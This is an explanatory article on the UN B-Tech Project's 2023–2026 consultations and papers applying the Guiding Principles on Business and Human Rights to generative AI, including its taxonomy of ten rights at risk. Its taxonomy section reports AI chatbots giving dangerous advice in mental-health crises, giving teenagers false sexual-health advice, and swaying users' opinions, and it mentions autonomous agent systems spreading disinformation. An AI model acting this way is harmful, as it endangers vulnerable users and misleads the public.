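# The UN Human Rights Office's B-Tech consultations on generative AI, 2023–2024

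## The UN Guiding Principles and how the consultations ran

The B-Tech Project, run by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the UN Human Rights Office), works out what international human rights standards mean for technology companies. In 2023 it began consulting companies, civil society groups, governments, investors and academics about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. Three papers came out of this work in November 2023: a foundational paper with recommendations, a taxonomy of human rights risks, and an overview of company practice. All three apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard that covers companies of every size in every industry. Further meetings followed in 2024.

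### The Guiding Principles

An earlier attempt at such a standard had failed. A UN expert body drafted norms that would have given companies, directly under international law, the same range of human rights duties that states had accepted by treaty. Business groups and human rights groups disagreed over the draft, few governments backed it, and the UN Commission on Human Rights declined to act on it. In 2005 the Commission created the post of special representative to start afresh. John Ruggie, who held the post, presented 31 principles, each with a commentary, in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011). They are meant to work out what existing standards imply for states and businesses and where the current rules fall short, and they create no new obligations in international law. The UN Human Rights Council, which had replaced the Commission, endorsed them in June 2011.

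The Principles rest on three pillars. States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by others, including companies, through policy, regulation and the courts. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding infringing people's rights and dealing with any harm in which they have a part. Victims need better access to remedy, since even serious efforts at prevention will miss some abuses. The state's duty is legal, while the company's responsibility is a standard of expected conduct that holds even where a government neglects its own obligations. Companies' legal liability remains largely a matter for national law. The Principles do not create binding law but leave room for it, and Ruggie advised governments to consider a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures.

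Companies meet their responsibility mainly through human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four parts. The company assesses its actual and possible effects on people, drawing on human rights expertise and consulting the groups it might affect. It acts on the findings by making someone at the right level responsible for the problem and funding the response. It tracks whether the response works, using indicators and feedback from the people concerned. And it explains to outsiders what it is doing, with formal reports where severe harm is a risk. Ruggie wanted due diligence to start as early as possible in a new activity, with fresh assessments before major decisions such as a product launch. Unlike ordinary corporate risk management, it has to cover risks to other people as well as to the company. Due diligence should help a company answer legal claims, but it does not by itself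 remove liability.

Under the Principles, what a company must do about a harm depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it. Suppose an employer screens job applications with an AI system that wrongly rejects women. The employer causes the discrimination, and must stop it and help to put it right. The developer that sold the system without testing it for bias may have contributed, because omissions count as well as acts. If so, it must end its contribution, help with the remedy, and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the employer's wrongful conduct, to reduce any remaining harm. A firm that rents computing power to the developer has probably neither caused the discrimination nor contributed to it, but its service may still be directly linked to the harm through a business relationship. That firm should use what leverage it has and try to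 gain more. If it cannot, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would itself hurt people. It does not have to provide the remedy. In a long chain of suppliers and customers, it can be hard to tell whether a company contributed to a harm or is only directly linked to it, and therefore whether it owes the victims a remedy.

A large company will often find more problems than it can handle at once, and it should then begin with the most severe. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it affects (scope) and how hard it is to undo (irremediability). Ruggie treated severity as relative, meaning that a company ranks each harm against the others it has found. It ranks them by their effect on people's rights, so a harm that costs the company almost nothing can come first. If the value chain (everyone who supplies, builds, adapts, deploys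 or uses the product) is too long to examine link by link, the company should likewise identify the general areas of greatest risk and prioritize those.

### B-Tech and its Community of Practice

OHCHR launched B-Tech in 2019 to apply these principles to the technology sector, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. Besides the generative AI project, the magazine lists a tool for institutional investors to question technology companies about their business models, a working group on involving affected people in design, and a programme for Africa. OHCHR had also consulted experts on technology companies before generative AI became a public concern, at a virtual meeting on 7 and 8 March 2022. The meeting covered state duties, regulation, corporate responsibility and remedy, according to AI for Good's *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights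 (OHCHR)*.

Much of that contact took place through the Community of Practice, a small group of company representatives who meet online through the year. When the group launched in May 2021, OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech launches Community of Practice with tech company representatives* (2021) described its sessions as confidential, with B-Tech publishing only the main themes. Later that year, OHCHR B-Tech's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021) listed the twelve participating companies: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone.

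Each company nominates two people, who attend all the core sessions on due diligence and remedy. Two or three outside experts, whom B-Tech calls "critical friends", join each of these sessions. The company also commits to sending its chief executive or another senior executive to a year-end dialogue with the High Commissioner. In other meetings, members are briefed on legal developments or meet with governments, investors, civil society and users of technology. One stated purpose of the group is to inform B-Tech's own guidance, so members help shape the advice B-Tech gives to them and their competitors.

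The 2021 list includes several of the largest developers of generative AI, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. It does not show which companies B-Tech consulted two years later.

### From consultation to publication, 2023

In November 2023, the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) referred to six months of research and consultation, which would put the start at about May. In September, B-Tech publicly called for human rights to anchor the development, deployment and regulation of generative AI, in a statement excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023).

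The best-documented meeting before publication is a workshop that B-Tech held with the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors concerned with free expression and privacy. The advance programme in the Global Network Initiative's *GNI EVENTS* (2023) lists it as an invitation-only workshop in Brussels on 24 October 2023, from 10:00 to 13:00.

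Sebastian Smart, a research fellow at Anglia Ruskin University in England, spoke on the first of three panels. Anglia Ruskin University (2023) reported that Smart presented a forthcoming study of AI regulation in nine Latin American countries. The panel then turned to two EU laws, the AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, while the directive requires large companies to look for human rights and environmental harm in their operations and supply chains.

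The second panel discussed policy coherence under the Guiding Principles. Ruggie had used that term to mean that a state should have the laws and processes it needs to carry out its human rights obligations, and that the departments that deal with business should know those obligations and act in line with them. Several new laws require companies to assess risk, and the practical worry is that their requirements might differ. The third panel discussed these assessments, focusing on generative AI and the case for basing them on human rights.

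Participants in Brussels that day also argued for addressing real, current risks before existential ones, meaning the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently end its control over its own future. According to Anglia Ruskin University, this argument came up at a separate event, the launch of *Freedom on the Net 2023*, an annual survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, which that year covered the use of AI for repression. *Invitation*, the announcement by Setu Bandh Upadhyay of the Global Network Initiative, lists the launch as running from 15:00 to 18:00 on the day of the workshop. Speakers there described how African debates had moved from treating technology as a means of participation to treating it as something that repressive governments also use against their opponents. A preference for addressing present harms is unsurprising at an event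 about censorship and surveillance. It is evidence of what people close to the consultations thought, but weaker evidence of what the workshop concluded.

B-Tech announced the three papers on 27 November 2023, at the start of the week the UN Forum on Business and Human Rights met in Geneva. The Forum discussed them in a session on 28 November. Richard Howitt, a corporate responsibility adviser and former member of the European Parliament, reported in Sustainable Brands that B-Tech gave the Forum around 30 recommendations and the taxonomy.

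Alex Walden, Google's global head of human rights, told the session how the company was bringing a human rights approach into its internal work. Walden said Google trained staff according to their function, gave them guidance on applying existing human rights standards, and tried to carry out assessments with the "speed and scale" that a fast-moving technology required. Howitt's report includes no example of a product that Google changed or held back because of an assessment.

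Mark Hodge, a vice-president of Shift, a non-profit organisation that specialises in the Guiding Principles, chaired the session. Hodge called on Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic to take the lead in due diligence, but said that everyone in the value chain should act, including investors. He also said that human rights practitioners had an obligation to learn the technology, just as the companies should learn to give human rights priority.

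The Generative AI Summit followed in Geneva on 30 November. It ran from 9:00 to 16:30, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit*, and was planned to present the papers, identify practical uses of the Guiding Principles and discuss how to apply them to generative AI. Media Rights Agenda's *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance* reported that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the summit with a call for governance based on human rights. Participants discussed obstacles to using the Principles and how both developers and deployers of generative AI should apply them. One panel discussed ranking the risks of generative AI products and involving affected people at each stage of development, according to the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI*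 (2024).

The papers were already public by the time of the Forum session and the Summit, so these events could test or promote the recommendations but could not have shaped the first published versions. Any outside influence on those versions came through the Brussels workshop and the less visible consultations earlier in 2023.

### Meetings in 2024 and after

B-Tech said in November 2023 that its findings, and the responses to them, would inform its work on generative AI in the following year. On 14 February 2024, UN officials discussed B-Tech's ideas at a public panel at Stanford University. Türk gave the keynote address, and Eileen Donahoe of the US State Department moderated the panel, which included Peggy Hicks of OHCHR and Google's Walden. The event does not count as one of the project's consultations. Stanford's Center for Human Rights and International Justice hosted it, according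 to Stanford HAI's *Where Generative AI Meets Human Rights* (2024). The programme, Stanford University's *The Human Rights Dimensions of Generative AI*, describes B-Tech's position but does not list the project among the co-sponsors.

The project included a workshop in Geneva on 30 May 2024. B-Tech organised it with the Global Network Initiative and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the EU Delegation to the UN hosted it. The Global Network Initiative's *Event Summary* (2024) reports over 60 experts, while PYMNTS's *AI Regulation and Human Rights* (2024), a news report of 3 June that drew on the EU's diplomatic service, reports over 70. The organisers, subject and timing match, so both figures refer to the same meeting.

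The workshop covered more than generative AI. Participants discussed how to assess the risks that algorithms pose to human rights, and how audits could check the companies' work. They considered two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest online platforms to assess and reduce certain risks and to undergo audits. The organisers asked which methods suit an AI audit, what data auditors need, how to make assessments comparable across companies, and what part supervisors, civil society and academics should play. According to PYMNTS, companies and assessors still lacked guidance on doing this work in line with the Guiding Principles, and technical staff needed to be brought into the discussion. Due diligence depends on these methods, so the workshop continued the work of the 2023 papers. The organisers presented their summary of 20 September 2024 as a selection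 of expert views, so it is not an agreed standard.

The project has since shifted its focus to product teams. On 8 July 2026, OHCHR and three partner organisations held a side event in Geneva on building human rights into AI development. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) reported that the panel discussed a B-Tech toolkit covering the whole life of an AI system, and that B-Tech was working on a guide to due diligence for individual products.

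### Who took part

Accounts of the meetings describe most participants by category. Sorting the named ones gives an uneven picture.

| Group | Participants named in the accounts | Participants described only as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Google, at the Forum session in 2023 and the Geneva workshop in 2024 | Industry at the Summit; private technology companies at the Geneva workshop |
| Civil society and academics | Shift, the Global Network Initiative and Anglia Ruskin University in 2023; Humane Intelligence and Brazil's InternetLab in 2024 | Civil society and academics at the Summit |
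| States | None | Governments at the Summit; diplomatic missions at the Geneva workshop |
| Investors | None | Investors at the Summit |
| International bodies | OHCHR throughout; the EU Delegation and the European Commission in 2024 | International organisations at the Summit |

Shift, the Global Network Initiative and BSR (a non-profit business network and consultancy on sustainability) helped B-Tech produce the papers. BSR and Shift also supported the Summit. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states with its own guidelines on responsible business, was less closely involved, and the Global Network Initiative does not list it among the papers' supporters. Speakers at the Forum session said that the OECD would probably produce due diligence guidance for AI companies in 2024, and an OECD representative joined the Geneva panel in July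 2026.

For the six most important months, B-Tech appears not to have published a list of the people it consulted or a record of their submissions. The drafting of the Guiding Principles is much better documented. Ruggie reported 47 international consultations by January 2011, opened the full draft to public comment for about ten weeks, and received some 100 written submissions. Those figures give some idea of how widely he consulted, though they don't show whose comments changed the text.

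Confidentiality may encourage company staff to speak more openly about failures, but it also makes influence hard to trace. In its account in UN Today, the project offers companies a "voice at the table" on regulation and a chance to build goodwill. Without a participant list or published submissions, a reader cannot tell how many companies gave their views before November 2023, how many critics answered them, which objections B-Tech rejected, or whether the consultations reached people whom generative AI had already harmed. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should publish enough information for outsiders to evaluate its response to a human rights problem. This standard does not bind a UN office, but B-Tech's consultation record would probably not meet it.

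## B-Tech's case for using the Guiding Principles

B-Tech's foundational paper, *Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI*, begins with the criticism that the AI initiatives of governments and international bodies in 2023 "have tended not to incorporate the due diligence expectations" of the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. Roehrl (2024) quotes the passage in *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business*, a policy brief for a UN forum on science and technology. According to the Global Network Initiative, High Commissioner Türk made a similar criticism at the Generative AI Summit, calling the policy initiatives then under way mostly inconsistent and saying that they often gave human rights too little emphasis.

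B-Tech proposed applying the UN Guiding Principles, which governments had endorsed in 2011. It made its case under three "headlines". State and company action should focus on effects on internationally agreed human rights. Governance should cover company conduct along the full value chain. Thorough due diligence by the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, should give the rest of the chain a basis for managing risk. The UN B-Tech Project attached practical recommendations to these headlines. Its announcement doesn't state how many, but Howitt's report on the Forum, Sustainable Brands' *From Historic Foundations to Today’s Debates on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a figure of around 30.

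### Rights as the measure of harm

B-Tech argues for starting from human rights because they direct attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality, supply norms that states have already agreed to, and give people from different fields a shared language. Howitt contrasted this approach with earlier debates about AI, which had relied on vaguer ideas of fairness, responsibility and ethics.

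Caitlin Kraft-Buchman of Women at the Table, a group that works on gender equality in technology, made a similar point at a UN meeting on internet policy in June 2025. According to the session transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *Incorporating human rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kraft-Buchman described ethical principles as à la carte and international human rights law as something everyone has agreed to. But Kraft-Buchman also said that North Americans tend to think of civil and political rights and leave out economic and social ones, such as the right to health. A company could therefore adopt the language of human rights and still overlook economic and social rights.

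In a September 2023 statement excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, B-Tech asked companies to consider the full range of human rights, because generative AI has so many applications, and then to deal with the most severe risks. It asked lawmakers to spell out the process they expect companies to follow, including proper notice, due process and non-discrimination in the companies' own systems.

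Agreed norms help a company know what to look for, but they don't settle every conflict between rights. A filter that stops a chatbot from producing hate speech protects some people from discrimination, but it may also block a historian's legitimate question about propaganda. International law requires restrictions on speech to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. That test developed mainly as a check on governments, and a product team has to apply something like it to millions of outputs at once.

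B-Tech's approach allows companies to keep their existing ethics and safety work. BSR later used the 2023 papers as the theoretical foundation for an industry-wide study, *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025). BSR found that the human rights approach overlaps with ethics and "trust and safety" programmes and complements them.

### The value chain and the smart mix

B-Tech divides the value chain into suppliers of AI knowledge and resources, actors in the life cycle of an AI system, and its users or operators. The categories match an OECD list that Roehrl reproduces. On that list, suppliers include content creators, data annotators, infrastructure providers and hardware manufacturers. The second group designs, trains, tests, distributes and monitors the system. The users include businesses, investors, private individuals and states, so governments are among the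 actors they have to regulate.

BSR defined the chain more narrowly, as data suppliers, foundation model developers, downstream developers (who build products on those models), deployers and individual users. It left out hardware and infrastructure, and treated investors and regulators as "adjacent". BSR acknowledged that no definitive description of the chain exists. The wider definition includes chip manufacturers and pension funds, but makes it harder to say what due diligence each owes for a harmful chatbot.

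BSR's example of hate speech shows why B-Tech wants governance to be so broad. Preventing a chatbot from producing hate speech may require adding filters to the application, training the underlying model further and removing harmful material from the training data. Different companies often control these steps, so a law that covered only the chatbot's operator would not cover the model or the data.

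For states, B-Tech recommends a smart mix of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements, with coherent policy at home and in international bodies. The September statement is more specific. It asks for:

- consistent due diligence on the most severe risks, covering both suppliers and end uses;
- incentives and enforcement provisions to accompany regulation;
- meaningful consultation by governments as well as companies;
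- easy and direct access to remedy.

Drawing on a 2021 working paper by Ana Beduschi and Isabel Ebert, Roehrl suggests tailoring the measures to different actors but holding every actor to the same compliance standards. The brief also proposes audits, reporting requirements or an independent oversight body to check that they comply.

A smart mix leaves governments wide discretion. One country could rely on fines and another mostly on voluntary guidance, and both could claim to have followed the advice. B-Tech's later tool for policymakers, the UNGPs Compass, offers a procedure for choosing measures. According to the CADE Project's *UNGPs Compass for tech regulation*, officials define the problem and their objective, look for gaps in existing law, choose a mix of measures and then design oversight. Before proposing anything new, they check whether data protection, cybercrime, company or labour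 law already deals with the risk, and whether it works in practice. They can then choose measures such as mandatory due diligence, liability rules, audits and certification.

In a 2025 report to the UN Human Rights Council on technology companies and AI, OHCHR asked more plainly for legal requirements. According to *United Nations*, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary of the report, OHCHR's advice to states includes requiring companies to conduct due diligence throughout the life of an AI system. OHCHR also says that companies that develop or deploy AI should set up effective grievance mechanisms and communicate openly about their human rights performance and risks. Nathalie Stadelmann of B-Tech, presenting the findings at the Internet Governance Forum, added that governments could use public procurement and technical standards to reward companies that respect rights.

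The 2025 report advises investors to favour companies that respect human rights in developing and using AI. Stadelmann also wanted public and private investors to pressure technology companies. In November 2025, B-Tech announced a partnership with the Project Liberty Institute (2025) on responsible AI investment. The partnership's stated aim is investment that does not undermine "data agency", roughly people's control over their own data.

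OHCHR then addressed states as developers, buyers and users of AI. The CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* describes a 2026 report in which OHCHR asks governments to carry out systematic due diligence themselves, especially for high-risk public and military uses.

### What a developer can know in advance

B-Tech's claim about foundation models makes practical sense because many products may depend on one model. If the developer finds a fault early, none of its customers inherits it. Some faults are also hard to fix later. BSR points out that retraining is expensive once a model has learned patterns from unrepresentative or privacy-invading data. Developers buy directly from the companies that control such data, so they have leverage over how those companies collect, label and document it.

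A developer usually cannot know every use of its model before release, so BSR concluded that comprehensive risk mitigation at the foundation model level may be neither possible nor appropriate. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion also suits large developers, since it leaves more of the work to their customers. BSR's members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and people from Google and OpenAI gave input on the assessment.

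Suppose a city welfare office builds an assistant on a general-purpose model to answer questions about benefits. Before release, the model's developer can test whether the model reveals personal information from its training data, invents legal rules or performs worse in some languages. The developer can't know the city's eligibility rules, which residents will rely on the assistant, or whether a wrong answer will cost someone a month's rent. The welfare office has to assess those things and decide when staff should check an answer and how a resident can challenge one. If the office finds that the assistant repeatedly performs poorly for Somali speakers, it may need the developer's help to correct the model.

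Not knowing the particular customer only partly excuses a developer. In a September 2020 paper, excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end use*, B-Tech asked companies to take all reasonable steps in designing, promoting, selling and licensing a product to avoid contributing to harms that others commit with it. A developer that can foresee its model being used for fraud or harassment has to act on that risk, even if it cannot name the future offender. Some companies also fill several roles. OpenAI develops models and runs ChatGPT, so it has to make the deployer's assessment for that product too.

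Deployers are often worse equipped to do their part. BSR notes that companies close to the use may understand the risks best but lack the money or technical skill to address them. B-Tech heard a similar point in July 2026 at a consultation on AI start-ups in Asia. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that smaller firms there often depend on large technology companies for models, computing power and data. Participants encouraged the large companies to share tools, expertise and testing resources.

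B-Tech called developers' due diligence "an important basis" for managing risk along the chain, but did not say it would be enough. Even as a basis, it depends on information reaching the customer. The welfare office gains little from the developer's tests unless it learns which languages they covered and what went wrong. Deployers also have to tell developers when they discover a problem. When several companies share in providing a remedy, BSR proposes a single point of contact so that victims are not passed from one company to another.

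### What companies were doing

The companion paper, *Responsible AI and Human Rights: An Overview of Company Practice*, covers companies' progress. B-Tech's announcement lists the paper without summarising its findings, but the September statement gives two examples of company practice. Google had assessed the human rights effects of its Celebrity Recognition API, a tool that lets software identify famous people in images. Microsoft had commissioned an assessment of its cloud and AI technologies for business customers. B-Tech concluded that a rights-based approach was a promising foundation for generative AI because some leading AI companies already endorsed and used it.

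The examples are good evidence that large technology companies can carry out such assessments, but weaker evidence that they can do so for foundation models. Recognising celebrities is a narrow task, so Google could work out in advance who might use the tool and whom it might harm. A general-purpose model is not limited to one task, which makes its users and the people it might harm harder to predict.

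Company representatives gave more recent accounts at the Internet Governance Forum in 2025. Google's Walden said that the company's board reviews human rights risks and that its AI principles build on its commitment to the Guiding Principles. Technical teams then look for problems through methods such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A representative of DNA, a Finnish telecoms company owned by Norway's Telenor, described reviewing the company's AI applications for human rights, security, privacy and data governance together. This is close to the deployer's assessment that a foundation model developer can't make. Both representatives were describing their own companies' work, and neither presented results that an outsider could check.

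Stadelmann told the same session that more companies were publishing statements on human rights, but that disclosure of how they conduct due diligence remained limited. Stadelmann considered this especially worrying in surveillance, migration and border control. BSR similarly concluded from its own assessments and interviews that many companies' systems for governing AI covered human rights inadequately or not at all, and that few human rights assessments of AI had been published in full. This is a serious weakness in B-Tech's argument about foundation models, because deployers cannot build on assessments they have no access to.

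### Guidance for product teams

B-Tech and BSR launched the B-Tech 2.0 AI Product Design Workstream in Geneva on 8 July 2026, according to the Global Network Initiative. The workstream covers products that companies build by customising or fine-tuning foundation models. It is meant to produce practical due diligence tools for product teams and to help civil society groups take part during product design.

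One of the planned tools is the Product-Level Human Rights Due Diligence Guide. According to the Global Network Initiative, a practical guide is planned for early 2027, along with one-page briefs and further consultations. As of December 2026, product teams do not yet have the guide, and what it will add can only be judged from the plans and from what people at the launch asked for.

One request was to write human rights requirements into a product's technical specifications. Pria Chetty, the executive director of Research ICT Africa, argued that the requirements would then move with the product, and that teams could adjust them in real time. For the welfare assistant, a company policy might promise equal treatment, and a specification could set a maximum error rate for each language that residents speak and forbid release until the assistant meets it. Engineers could test against that limit,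 and managers would have a reason to delay a launch if the assistant exceeded it. The danger is that the team attends only to what it can measure and overlooks harms that are harder to specify, such as the humiliation of being wrongly accused of fraud.

Participants also wanted teams to treat representative training and evaluation data as necessary for scientific validity. On this view, a test that leaves out many of the people who will use a product is a bad test. They also asked B-Tech to keep to the Guiding Principles rather than create a separate process.

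The 2025 OHCHR report contains advice on consultation that a product team could use. As Stadelmann summarised it, companies should involve affected people early and throughout, give them the resources to participate, and explain how their views changed the outcome. The eight practitioner guides that BSR published with its 2025 assessment, with input from B-Tech, give more detailed instructions on subjects including impact assessment, risk mitigation and remedy.

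## The taxonomy of ten rights at risk

The UN B-Tech Project's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI*, the supplement to its foundational paper, covers ten human rights in the order of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Product teams can use it to identify the kinds of harm to look for when assessing their products. For each right, the taxonomy explains briefly why generative AI puts that right at risk, quotes articles from human rights treaties and declarations, and gives examples with sources in the endnotes.

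| Right | Articles of the Universal Declaration | Number of examples | One of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from physical and psychological harm | 3, 5 | 4 | A chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in a mental health crisis |
| Equality before the law and protection against discrimination | 2, 7 | 5 | A model works badly for speakers of languages with little training data |
| Privacy | 12 | 7 | A company retrains its model on private details that users typed in |
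| Property | 17, 27 | 4 | A developer trains a model on protected texts without the authors' consent |
| Freedom of thought, religion, conscience and opinion | 18, 19 | 5 | A chatbot that imitates a person sways its user's opinions |
| Freedom of expression and access to information | 19 | 5 | Harassers use fake content to frighten a journalist into silence |
| Taking part in public affairs | 21 | 6 | A fake video of an election official gives the wrong voting hours |
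| Work and gaining a living | 23 | 6 | An employer replaces workers in a labour dispute with AI tools |
| Rights of the child | 25 | 4 | A teenager asks a chatbot about sexual health and gets false advice |
| Culture, art and science | 27 | 3 | Synthetic art crowds out art made by people |

The taxonomy lists its examples in 49 bullet points. Lazzaro's Fortune article, *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (2024), gave a figure of over 50, which is easy to reach because some bullets contain several harms. A count of distinct risks would be lower because some appear under more than one right. Poor performance in less widely used languages appears under equality, expression and culture, and targeted advertising appears under privacy and freedom of thought.

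B-Tech calls these examples real-world cases but words most of them as things that may happen. Their evidence varies. For dangerous chatbot advice, B-Tech cites news reports of a man's suicide and of an eating disorder charity that suspended its chatbot. For the claim that generative AI could help traffickers lure victims, it cites a UNICEF article on Boko Haram and a UN recommendation on trafficking, both from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Its only source for the example about children relying too much on chatbots is a Wall Street Journal article on chatbots and political beliefs.

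### Why rights rather than "safe" or "fair"

B-Tech also argues in the taxonomy that human rights are a good starting point because they are more specific than words such as "safe", "fair", "responsible" or "ethical", and closer to the experience of the people at risk. A developer might call an image generator safe because it refuses to draw gore, and fair because it draws women as engineers as often as men. But neither word would lead the developer to ask whether the people in the training photographs agreed to their use, a question that the right to privacy raises.

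Rights also come with existing duties for states and companies, and with institutions and social movements that already work to protect them. They also set a threshold, since a harm has to affect someone's basic dignity to count, but B-Tech doesn't apply it strictly. Under the right to work, it includes small online businesses that lose advertising revenue when chatbots keep readers away from their sites. That loss could end an owner's livelihood or only mean a poor quarter, and the taxonomy has no test to tell which.

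B-Tech also sorts risks by how new they are. Some are old risks that generative AI makes worse. For example, companies now hold far more personal data because chatbots send them text that a word processor could keep on its owner's computer. B-Tech considers other risks new in kind, because people increasingly develop and express their thoughts with these tools, and because individuals, including criminals, have gained programming abilities that used to belong mainly to large organisations.

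B-Tech's third set of risks, which were still emerging in 2023, included military uses. It also included a concern from the experts B-Tech consulted that several models could be combined into one system that generates its own inputs and outputs and could spread disinformation by itself. B-Tech's source for such systems is a March 2023 post about an autonomous agent built on GPT-4, a kind of agent that is now an ordinary product.

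Iverna McGowan, an adviser at OHCHR, drew a similar distinction in the UNRIC interview *Protecting human rights in an AI-driven world*. Her example was consent to the use of personal data, an old problem that can reach a new scale when training data is scraped from the web. The distinction is useful to lawmakers, who can build on existing law for old risks but may have nothing to build on for new ones. But B-Tech doesn't label the 49 examples this way, so readers have to sort most of them themselves.

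### A worked case: sexualised images of a real person

Suppose someone copies a local journalist's photograph from social media, uses an image app to sexualise it, and sends the result to the journalist's colleagues. The app runs on another company's foundation model.

B-Tech lists non-consensual sexualised images under freedom from physical and psychological harm, and says women and girls are at heightened risk. The case also involves several other rights. The Universal Declaration's article on privacy also protects people's honour and reputation, and B-Tech's section on privacy cites an article on deepfake pornography. Free expression is at stake if the journalist stops reporting. Equality is also at stake if the app's users mainly target women, although B-Tech doesn't list sexualised images under that heading.

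If the person in the photograph were 15, the rights of the child would also apply. B-Tech's section on children quotes the treaty article that protects them from sexual abuse, but B-Tech mentions AI-generated child sexual abuse material only under physical and psychological harm, so a team that read only the section on children would miss it.

The app's product team can use the taxonomy for part of the first step of human rights due diligence. According to the UN Guiding Principles, a company assessing its impact typically identifies who may be affected, catalogues the relevant human rights standards and issues, and projects how its activity could cause harm. The taxonomy provides much of the catalogue and a first indication of who is at risk. The team still has to find out how its app could produce such pictures. It also has to consult people who might be targeted or, if it can't reach them,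 experts who work with them.

The company then has to judge severity, for which the taxonomy gives no method. The harm is grave in scale, since the picture can humiliate the journalist and may endanger their career or safety. The scope is one person in this incident, but the company has to consider everyone whose photograph a user might upload. The harm is also very hard to undo, because nobody can be sure of having deleted every copy. A team that ranked its problems by severity would put this one near the top, well above visual flaws such as badly drawn hands.

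What each company should do about the harm depends on two factors, which BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* calls attribution (how the company is connected to the harm) and leverage. The user caused the harm by choosing the photograph, making the picture and sending it. But the corporate responsibility in the Guiding Principles doesn't cover private individuals, so dealing with the user is up to the state, through its laws, police and courts.

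The app maker probably contributed to the harm if it let anyone upload a stranger's photograph and sexualise it. It should end its contribution, perhaps by blocking sexualised edits of photographs of real people. It should also help remedy the harm, for example by deleting the picture from its servers and preserving evidence if the journalist wants to go to court.

The role of the foundation model's developer is harder to classify. It may have contributed to the harm if it could foresee this misuse and released the model without safeguards. If it built in filters and prohibited such pictures in its licence, and the app maker removed the filters, the developer is more likely to be only directly linked to the harm. It would then owe the journalist no remedy but should still use its leverage over the app maker. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can threaten to cut the app off,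 but one that has published the model for download has much less leverage after release than before.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, it also matters how crucial a business relationship is to the company. A relationship is crucial if it provides something essential for which there is no reasonable alternative. Even then, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. One image app is unlikely to be crucial to a large developer, so the developer would have little excuse for waiting.

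B-Tech lists overbroad moderation, such as a filter that stops artists or satirists, as a risk to free expression. The taxonomy also includes the risk from sexualised pictures of real people, but it doesn't rank the two. An app maker can compare them by severity. A satirist can usually make the point in another way, while a journalist shown in a sexualised picture can't withdraw it. The app maker could therefore justify a narrow filter on such pictures more easily than a ban on all nudity. It should then use complaints and feedback from victims to check whether the filter works, and publish the results.

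### Gaps, errors and dates

B-Tech acknowledges that it did not try to list every risk. A company's assessment cannot stop at the ten headings, because the Guiding Principles require companies to consider all internationally recognised human rights. The conclusion mentions education and due process as rights that generative AI might enhance, but neither has its own heading, so a company selling a chatbot to schools or courts would have to assess the risks to those rights separately.

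The taxonomy also contains errors in its legal references. Under physical and psychological harm, B-Tech quotes a right to "the best attainable state of physical and mental health" and credits it to Article 16 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That article covers recognition as a person before the law, as the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to recognition as a person* confirms. The health clause comes from Article 16 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, whose text appears on the African Court's *Article 16* page, so B-Tech seems to have named the wrong treaty. The African Charter is a regional treaty, so a company operating in Europe or Asia could not rely on the clause as B-Tech presents it.

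B-Tech also dates General Assembly Resolution 59, on freedom of information, to 1949. The UN's record, *Calling of an International Conference on Freedom of Information* (1946), dates it to 14 December 1946. B-Tech also miscopies the resolution, which calls "the willingness and capacity" to use press freedom without abuse indispensable, by writing "of willingness". One endnote credits a Forbes article to The Guardian. None of these errors undermines B-Tech's argument, but McGowan told UNRIC that people implementing the EU's AI Act have used the taxonomy. Anyone drafting legal text should check its quotations first.

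Its date can also cause confusion, because the UN B-Tech Project announced the paper on 27 November 2023 but some copies are dated May 2024. Roehrl gives the November date and lists the same ten rights, and on 2 January 2024 the Global Network Initiative described the papers as recently released. B-Tech probably revised the text and uploaded it again. B-Tech's copy on Issuu, a document-hosting site, cites an Associated Press report of 17 January 2024, so B-Tech must have changed the text on or after that day. A number in the copy's web address looks like a timestamp for 27 May 2024. A late-May upload would also explain why Lazzaro called the report recent on 6 June.

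All the sources published after the announcement are in the section on public affairs, and most concern deepfakes and chatbots in elections. The revision therefore seems to have updated the election material at the start of a year with many elections. Unlike the first version, it could also reflect comments from the UN Forum and the Generative AI Summit.

### Two warnings and the later evidence

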